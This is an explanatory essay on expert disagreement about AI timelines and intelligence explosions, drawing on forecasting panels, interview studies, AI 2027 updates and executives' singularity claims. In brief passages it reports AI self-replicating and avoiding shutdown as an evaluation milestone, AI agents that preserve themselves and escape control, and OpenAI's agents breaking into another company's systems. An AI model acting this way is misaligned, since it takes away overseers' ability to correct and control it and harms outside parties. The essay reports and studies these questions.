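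The best evidence that researchers fall into camps comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey. The median respondent from the AGI conferences gave superintelligence a 90% chance within 30 years of HLMI, while no other group's median was above 60%. The standard deviation of all the answers was 35 points, compared with about 29 for answers spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and 50 for two equal camps answering 0% and 100%. But if the group medians stand in for the group means, differences between the four groups account for only about a quarter of the variance, and disagreement within the groups accounts for the rest.

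Some communities mostly expect superintelligence to follow AGI, and a survey that recruits from one of them will mostly reflect that view. Among researchers who publish at the main conferences, opinions span the whole range, with no clear division into groups. The public debate probably looks more polarised because the people who take part tend to hold views near the extremes, while someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of an intelligence explosion has less reason to write an essay about it.

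Even if the answers to each question are spread smoothly, researchers could still fall into two groups with different sets of beliefs. Perhaps those who find the intelligence-explosion argument convincing also expect superintelligence within two years of HLMI, while those who reject it expect a plateau. Medians and percentages for each question can't show this, but comparing the same people's answers to both questions can. Of the 352 participants in 2016, 232 rated the argument and 213 estimated the chance of vastly better AI, so at least 93 did both. If the two groups exist, those two answers should be strongly correlated.

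## Forecasting panels and paired debates

The Forecasting Research Institute keeps questioning the same people so that it can score their answers, whereas the large surveys draw a new sample of researchers each time and nobody checks later which respondents were right. The Institute's panel includes 339 experts who make forecasts every month, according to Tetlock and Karger's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Of these, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters, who earned the title in earlier tournaments on geopolitics, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

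Panellists also explain their forecasts, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds. The explanations matter because people can make the same forecast for very different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round in which experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions. But some attributed the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue dramatically without any increase in staff.

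Forecasts differed little between the professions on the panel but widely between individuals. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of professional groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

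### AGI by 2050, on a demanding definition

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked panellists when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The imaginary system M, which beat or equalled the best professionals at 95 kinds of task out of 100, would fail this test if choosing research problems and leading teams made up more than a tenth of the tasks in even one occupation.

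A system that passed would already have covered much of the distance to superintelligence. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post instead requires a system to exceed top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. On Morris and colleagues' scale, such a system would count as superintelligence. Panellists who had the footnote's version in mind would have been forecasting both events at once.

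The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, but their median year is 2047. Both years assume that AGI arrives this century, and leaving out the condition makes the forecasts sound earlier than they are. Multiplying the experts' figures together gives only a 40% chance by 2050, and an even chance not until about 2057. (Strictly, medians from different questions can't be combined like this, but the result should be roughly right.)

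None of these years is a forecast of superintelligence. The panel came closest to forecasting it in its answers on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave an 11% chance that AI would reach level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5%.

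The experts' other answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If only AGI could matter as much as the rise of humans, these answers together imply that AGI arriving by then would have about even odds of mattering that much almost immediately. This comparison mixes averages with medians, and a technology's impact isn't the same as its intelligence. Still, someone who expects AGI in 2050 may not be sceptical about what would follow it.

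The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. The average level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. But over the same nine months of AI news, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

### What 23% meant

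In 2025 the institute described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The experts' average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the "moderate" scenario in between.

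Experts forecast what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for reality. Their figure for the rapid scenario was 23%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* misreported this as the chance of the scenario happening, and the institute's own report had already made the same mistake.

Suppose one forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to be easily impressed and choose "rapid" anyway. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 23%, although the first gives the rapid scenario no chance. So the average answer doesn't show how likely the experts thought the rapid scenario was.

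Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute changed its wording. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. But the correction doesn't change the answers panellists gave. One participant in the forecasting later admitted misdescribing the question in the same way, so some panellists may have entered probabilities instead.

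The phrase "best match" also makes the question less informative about superintelligence, because a world with machines far beyond the rapid scenario, the highest one offered, would still count as rapid. A system could do everything the rapid scenario describes and still fall well short of the DeepMind report's threshold, though Gizmodo more or less equates the scenario with superintelligence.

The panellists' written reasons are more informative than their percentages. One sceptic argued that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years, and that every job looks easy to people who don't do it. Another expected thousands or even millions of bottlenecks that would become visible only once everything around them had sped up. On the other side, a panellist argued that if METR's time horizons kept growing at the same rate, by 2030 AI would be doing software tasks that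 take people weeks or months, and considered this only *moderate* progress.

Here too, the sceptics are mostly talking about how fast AI changes the economy, while the other panellist is talking about what the systems can do. The institute later separated questions of this kind in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* by asking panellists to forecast the consequences of particular scenarios for AI progress. If it asked them to assume that AGI existed in 2030 and to forecast when superintelligence would follow, their doubts about when AGI will arrive would not affect the answer.

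### Pairing the worried with the sceptical

The institute had earlier tried to get people with opposing views to resolve their differences. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a project with 22 participants. The worried participants were all experts in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They discussed one another's arguments and worked together to identify events before 2030 that would change their minds.

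Neither group changed its forecasts much. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. One of the best test questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would discover that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

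The two groups agreed about the technology far more than these figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. So the sceptics' view didn't depend on AI staying below human level. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants put more weight on how unusual it would be to share the planet with more capable minds.

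The project was about danger, so it measured disagreement about takeoff only indirectly. The participants had already discussed the issues at length, which makes it less likely that more discussion would bring the two sides together. A few years of ordinary evidence might not help either, since both groups expected much the same near future.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has published forecasts that show how its views have changed. When it released *AI 2027* in April 2025, his median forecast for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He kept 2027 in the scenario because he still considered it the single most likely year.

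In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, gave an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. A company would choose such an AI, with no human researchers, over the world's best human team without AI.

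Three months later the group's forecasts moved sharply in the other direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress much. They also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually everything, before 2028.

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason. From METR's figures, the group estimated that AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress there by about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. The group then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

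| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in models' judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in how much each point on the capabilities index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
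| Run the full model, keeping only the runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their data. Several rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's study of it, so an error in either would shift more than one date in the same direction. The full model also has to rely on its rare fast runs, and it would keep the wrong runs if METR's estimate is too high. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic is progressing 1.3 times as fast, and AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their work may contain errors. They also couldn't establish why their earlier model had missed the acceleration.

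Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to reach the opposite conclusion. He finds that AI succeeds on much shorter tasks in their real research than METR's benchmark implies. At OpenAI, the length of internal tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. He makes little or no use of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't released anything as detailed, so each side may be right about the companies it looked at. But if Naam is right about OpenAI, the acceleration at Anthropic isn't yet happening across AI research as a whole.

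People who largely accept METR's findings still disagree about the date. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the November update goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also wonders why anyone needed METR's findings before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). His forecast and the AI Futures Project's both assume that nobody slows down, so neither can be scored properly if the companies do.

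### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil part

Kokotajlo debated Arvind Narayanan in June 2025, in Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025). Narayanan objects to the whole picture of AI as a potential superintelligence, so a pair of probabilities can't capture their disagreement. Ege Erdil accepts that picture and assigns it a probability, so his November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo is more useful for finding where the two disagree.

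Patel writes in his introduction that Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In the conversation, Erdil says "maybe" 10–20%, and the figure for Kokotajlo also comes from him. Erdil is describing a slightly different event, the strong form of the software loop. He also gives it three years, whereas the end of 2028 was only 25 months away.

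Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and more likely than not that progress will then accelerate a lot. If those phrases mean 55% and 70%, the chance of an intelligence explosion that begins with automation in 2027 is about 39%. To get above 50%, he has to include explosions that start later. For example, an 80% chance of full automation within three years would bring the total to 56%.

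They disagree mainly about that loop. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence that it will run through many orders of magnitude, though he doesn't rule it out. In terms of the growth equation, they disagree about whether returns to research stay high enough for long enough when the number of chips available for experiments can't increase.

METR's findings don't settle this, because Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed. Even if faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, progress might still slow if compute stopped growing.

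With other people, Erdil has mainly disagreed about a different question: when AI will drive substantial economic growth. He debated this with his then colleague Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. Erdil expected such growth to take 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected 10 to 15, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. They disagreed about whether acting independently on long tasks is a much harder problem for AI than specialised skills such as mathematics. A debate shows where two particular people disagree, so a different opponent can bring out a different disagreement.

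Erdil also seems to have brought his forecast forward by more than a decade, while remaining the sceptic in the discussion. In an earlier interview with Patel, the segment on Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's forecast was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, though AGI and full automation aren't identical events.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities aren't hugely different, and that even Erdil's is high enough to require a serious plan. The next three years may not show who was right. If Kokotajlo's probability of an explosion in that time is 55% and Erdil's is 15%, an observer who starts out trusting them equally should put about 79% on Kokotajlo's view after an explosion. If none happens, the observer should put only about 65% on Erdil's view, because Kokotajlo also thought that outcome quite likely.

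Their predictions for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online game shop.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated what AI would achieve on well-defined tests. Gizmodo reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI did so in 2025. The 2025 panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result stands, AI reached that milestone about a year after the forecast.

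The panel may be making the same mistake again. In spring 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert still predicted that AI would reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. If this measure doubled every seven months, as in the older and slower of METR's trends, it would reach eight hours by early 2027.

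Some influential early forecasts were also too slow. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, and Tom Davidson had forecast advanced AI from trends in spending, chips and algorithms. A retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that they were close on spending and on computing power per dollar, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a gain of less than fourfold, and 200% to more than 240-fold. Cotra had based her estimate mostly on a single paper about progress on one image-recognition task. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that she now says some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she also wants far more and better evidence.

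*AI 2027* overestimated how much AI would speed up research, the prediction most relevant to superintelligence. Its authors later found that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. But Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By November, the authors thought the boost was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution grew extraordinarily fast in between, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

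A forecaster can therefore be right about benchmarks and wrong about the feedback loop. People can build better models without AI's help, so scores would rise whether or not AI was speeding up its own development. Someone who expected AI to master every test but remain mediocre at directing research would have predicted much the same scores as someone who expected an intelligence explosion. Accurate benchmark forecasts are a good reason to trust a forecaster about next year's benchmarks, but they do little to show which view of superintelligence is right.

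Kokotajlo has made a similar point about his own record. His 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, extended fairly ordinary trends, and its predictions held up well. He considers *AI 2027* more speculative because, after about two years, the scenario departs from those trends and the intelligence explosion begins.

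## Workplaces, incentives and stakes

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that researchers at the few companies building the most capable models tended to think differently from researchers at universities. The Forecasting Research Institute found little difference between the professions on its panel, but it treats the AI industry as one group, so a difference specific to those companies might not show up.

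### Twenty-five interviews

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. They found seven by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at two AI conferences in 2024. They found the other ten through professional contacts or by asking earlier participants to recommend people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them.

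Seven participants worked at a frontier company and four used to work at one. In this study, the frontier companies were xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine participants were at universities (three professors, a postdoctoral researcher and five PhD students), three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers used the term "intelligence explosion" for a loop that eventually no longer needs people. They also asked how participants' expectations compared with *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from roughly AGI to superintelligence within a year, but they don't report how many participants gave each answer.

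Field read the transcripts and identified the recurring themes himself. The researchers used Claude to sort participants by their overall position on four questions, such as how clear the path to automated research was. They gave it the anonymised transcripts one at a time and let it answer "unsure".

| What participants said | How many of 25 |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
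| AI will progress from coding assistant to autonomous researcher | 17 |
| Technical constraints make explosive growth doubtful | 16 |
| Having research ideas is a different skill from carrying them out | 15 |
| Computing power could be a limit | 11 |
| Data could be a limit | 5 |
| AI can't achieve recursive self-improvement | 1 or 2 |

Nearly everyone accepted that recursive improvement was possible. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, and those two mainly disliked the term. People evidently don't need to be confident of an explosion to worry about one. Of the 25 participants, 20 considered automated research one of the most urgent risks and 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have done both.

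Laboratory researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. University researchers were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce an idea that changes the field, partly because even experts often can't recognise such an idea in advance. Two participants thought that AI would generate ideas easily and that the hard part would be telling good ones from bad.

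The division had exceptions. One of the professors saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, given enough computing power. A researcher at a frontier company expected change to be gradual and objected to treating self-improvement as something that suddenly works. Former laboratory researchers had mixed views.

The groups also differed in how much they had thought about the subject. Everyone at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement and that the company encouraged it. Several academics had hardly considered it. Some of the disagreement may therefore be between people with a settled view and people answering more or less on the spot.

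With groups this small, chance could produce a large difference. Suppose that six of the seven laboratory researchers had called the path clear but only four of the nine academics had. (These numbers are invented.) Even if workplace had no effect on their answers, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about one time in eight.

The sample wasn't random either. Some participants came through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study, and people who find the subject silly may have been more likely to decline. No second reader checked Field's coding, and some of the study's totals are inconsistent. For example, it reports both that one participant rejected the possibility of self-improvement and that two did. The counts also depend partly on what people brought up, so the 14 who didn't mention computing power may still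 think it matters. Field and colleagues make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe.

### Five explanations for the divide

Participants had their own theories about why laboratories and universities disagree. One former laboratory researcher thought the main reason was first-hand experience, because people inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years ago and how the arguments that progress would stop turned out to be false.

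This is a difference in evidence, since the companies use their models for months before outsiders see them. If it explains the divide, outsiders who get the same access should come to agree with insiders. The closest thing to a test is the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic, where its staff concluded that progress had roughly doubled in speed. But METR took that possibility seriously beforehand. A better test would give the same access to several sceptical professors and record their forecasts before and after.

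The difference in access may grow. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for expecting internal use, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned the shortage of computing power, and one of them estimated that $100,000 of it might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. Participants in ten interviews raised the opposing argument that companies need revenue and investment too badly to hold back their best products.

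Several laboratory researchers pointed to selection, since "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies. To separate this from the effect of working there, someone would have to follow the same people through the move, because their views should change afterwards only if experience is responsible. The believers may still be right, since good evidence may have persuaded them to join. But selection does mean that agreement among employees can't be counted as many independent judgements.

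More sceptical participants thought that frontier companies exaggerate because they depend on investors. A start-up founder said that the laboratories have to raise another $20 billion or so every year and need to manage investors' expectations. If laboratory researchers make their claims to attract investment, they should sound less convinced in anonymous interviews. These interviews were anonymous, and the laboratory researchers still took an intelligence explosion seriously. Anonymity doesn't remove every incentive, because people with shares in a company may sincerely come to believe what would make the shares valuable. But researchers also have reasons to find the belief unwelcome. In six interviews, participants worried that people would lose their jobs or relevance, and a professor expected that companies would need fewer researchers.

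A company's commercial interests don't determine its researchers' opinions either. Yann LeCun was already a prominent critic of language models while he worked at Meta, which needs investors' confidence as much as its rivals do.

The academic habit of criticism could push in the other direction. Peer review rewards people for finding faults, and university researchers remember decades in which AI failed to deliver what its promoters promised. One professor described scepticism as part of the culture and said that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. This habit should make academics doubt bold claims of every kind, including claims that progress is about to stall. If they are much harder on predictions of an intelligence explosion than on equally weak predictions of a plateau, rigour alone doesn't explain the difference.

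Forecasting records provide another check, since people who habitually doubt AI progress should repeatedly underestimate it. But superforecasters, who don't have to be academics, were even more cautious than experts about AI winning the mathematical gold medal, so academic culture can't be the only reason people underestimate AI.

Fear of ridicule is the easiest explanation to test, because its effect should disappear when people speak anonymously. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a laboratory researcher thought that academics worried about losing funding. In the anonymous survey of 2016, half of the researchers gave the intelligence-explosion argument more than a 40% chance of being broadly correct. That is surprisingly high for an idea that academics supposedly can't discuss, so some researchers probably believe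 it but don't say so publicly. But academics were also anonymous in these interviews, and they were still more doubtful than laboratory researchers. If ridicule contributes to this difference, it may do so by discouraging academics from studying the subject, which would leave them with less evidence.

Evidence from China could help separate the effects of culture and experience on researchers' views, because Chinese companies also build advanced models but may see a different purpose for them. A Chinese professor told the interviewers that people in China generally don't expect an intelligence explosion any time soon, and that Chinese AI companies mostly want to make money from applications. If people who do similar technical work in Hangzhou and San Francisco reach different conclusions, the work itself can't be what convinces them. The evidence so far is one professor's impression, and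 Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative.

Interviewing the same 25 people again could test more directly whether evidence drives their opinions. In 22 of the interviews, participants named milestones to watch for or evidence that would considerably change their view. The PhD student who doubted that models could have groundbreaking ideas would be impressed if an AI proposed a new way of refining trained models and showed that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in fields they hadn't trained on. Participants who are driven by evidence should change their minds when their own milestones are reached. If they don't, habit or loyalty probably matters more than evidence.

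### Tools and agents

In an earlier paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field tried to explain a related disagreement about whether AI threatens humanity. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

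Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. The table covers five of the statements and gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each one, followed by each group's average rating.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
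| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry rated these statements similarly, always within 0.3 points of each other, while safety researchers' ratings were far from both. This suggests that working for a company doesn't by itself make people expect dramatic outcomes. However, the survey didn't separate frontier companies from the rest of industry. The safety researchers' averages are also all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

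Field found that certain beliefs tended to go together. Some respondents thought of AI as a tool that would have no goals of its own and that people could always switch off. Others thought of it as an agent that would try to preserve itself and might escape control. He describes these as two distinct worldviews, but many people don't fit neatly into either. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate them, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

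He also suggests that some sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments rather than opposed to them. Only 21% knew a fair amount or more about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the concept better were less likely to consider the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation could also arise because worried people read more about safety.

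Only one part of Field's survey could have shown cause and effect, and it gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. None of them clearly changed people's opinions, though reading a short passage is not the same as knowing a field.

The survey measured views on risk and had no question about whether or how soon superintelligence would follow AGI. Field also defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which many people would place well on the way to superintelligence. The survey does give a reason to think that people adopt several views about AI together. If so, a person's opinion about takeoff may come partly from their general picture of what AI is.

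### Claims that the singularity has arrived

In 2026, company heads brought the dispute to a much larger audience. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on X on 22 July that "We are in the Singularity", and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said much the same on a podcast three days later. A year earlier, Altman had written more cautiously of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and made clear that he didn't mean an AI system updating its own code without people.

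Some of the people who rejected the claim worry more than almost anyone about superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, replied that rapid progress isn't the same thing as the singularity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed it himself, since Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Nick Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but he thought that current systems still lacked the ability to keep learning. He compared using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

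The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of these executives had defined the word. He tried several definitions and found that none fitted, because people can still turn AI off, haven't merged with it, and have built nothing close to the machine Good described in 1965. He also pointed to companies that boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. But Marcus accepts that superintelligence may come one day, though probably not this decade, and that it could escape control if safety doesn't improve a great deal. He and Altman disagree much more about how far along AI is than about whether superintelligence is possible.

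### Accusations of marketing

Marcus regards outlandish claims as practically part of a chief executive's job. Jensen Huang of Nvidia instead accuses AI leaders of exaggerating the danger. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) takes its title from what he said in September about people who predict the end of the world. He suggested that AI companies want relief from existing laws, although he also said he didn't know their motives.

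Huang has his own interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use. He made his clearest statement about something like superintelligence in January. According to Huy Đức's *Jensen Huang*, he said that he knew of no researcher with any realistic ability to create "God AI", a system with supreme command of human language, genes, proteins and physics, and that it would certainly not appear soon. In September he said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was AGI, and that it had been trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Marcus asked whether Huang didn't have a financial incentive to say so, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

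Huang's two opinions suit a chipmaker's interests. If AGI is here, customers have more reason to buy chips, and if superintelligence isn't coming, governments have less reason to restrict what customers do with them. This commercial interest is a reason not to take his word for it, but it doesn't make him wrong. The same applies to a laboratory that calls its own product dangerously powerful, since the warning also promotes the product.

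Jacobs (2026) notes in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that the term "AGI" affects billion-dollar contracts and risk clauses at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. People with a stake in such contracts have a financial reason, apart from any scientific one, to care how AGI is defined.

One way to judge sincerity is to look for actions that put the speaker at a disadvantage. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI has paused training of its most capable models. A pause is much harder to explain as marketing than a podcast remark is, because it gives competitors time to catch up. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, so the pause is better evidence that OpenAI takes present dangers seriously than that it expects superintelligence.

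Investors' behaviour offers another check on what executives say. The economist Basil Halperin argues that if people expected AI to cause explosive growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. His rule of thumb is about one percentage point for each extra point of growth, so annual growth of around 10% should bring real rates close to 10%. Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, but they are still nowhere near that level. Investors as a group don't seem to expect explosive growth soon. Having money at stake gives them a reason to be accurate, but they have no more experience of an intelligence explosion than anyone else.

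### Who moves the bar

Believers often complain that sceptics change the test whenever AI passes it. The former laboratory researcher who remembered so many failed predictions made a version of this complaint. If sceptics discount every achievement, no evidence could change their minds.

Marcus has a good answer, because he committed himself in advance. Eighteen months before his reply to Altman and Musk, he made a ten-task bet on AI's abilities with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. By his count, AI can now do no more than two of the tasks. But he set a high standard. Roytburg says the tasks include learning a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. She presents the list as a test of whether AI matches a well-educated adult, but most well-educated adults couldn't write that screenplay. Marcus describes the standard as matching or beating the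 best human, which is much closer to superintelligence than to AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it.

Believers also change their standards, usually by lowering them. In March, Huang adopted an interviewer's billion-dollar test for AGI, but he didn't mention it in September when he said that Astra was AGI. Altman went from talking about a "larval" form of self-improvement to talking about the singularity in about a year. AI improved a great deal in that time, but it still couldn't develop its own successor.

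Researchers sometimes have a good reason to change a test, because a model can pass a benchmark without being able to do the work it was supposed to represent. They can show good faith by explaining what the old test missed and finalizing the new one before anybody knows how AI will do on it.

### The 22 authors

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 18 others in publishing *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan. Thirteen of the 22 list a university among their affiliations, so some academics take an explosion seriously. But all 22 chose to sign, so their names are weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree.

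The paper's central calculation assumes AI that matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs. One company's computing power could then support the equivalent of millions of these researchers. If returns to research stay at the level that Ho and Whitfill estimate and no other bottleneck appears, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about 18 months.

The authors qualify this calculation in several ways. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold AI back. They think the gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close. They also accept that AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, and that even generally superhuman AI might not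 speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. A careful sceptic could agree with nearly all of this, but the authors insist that the possibility of an explosion is serious enough to prepare for now.

Olson (2026) begins *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* by reporting that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, although Hinton and Bengio had written "could". Olson later explains that they consider an explosion far from certain. Someone who read only the opening would think Hinton and Bengio were confident it would happen, and might argue against a claim they hadn't made.

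### Policies that follow from each view

People argue fiercely about takeoff partly because policy depends on the answer. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups whose views imply incompatible policies. They work for Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so they have a position in this debate.

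| Expectation | What it recommends | The cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance: superintelligence comes soon, and whoever builds it first can control it | Build it before rivals do, and perhaps stop them from building it | Conflict over an advantage that never appears, or loss of control because of the rush |
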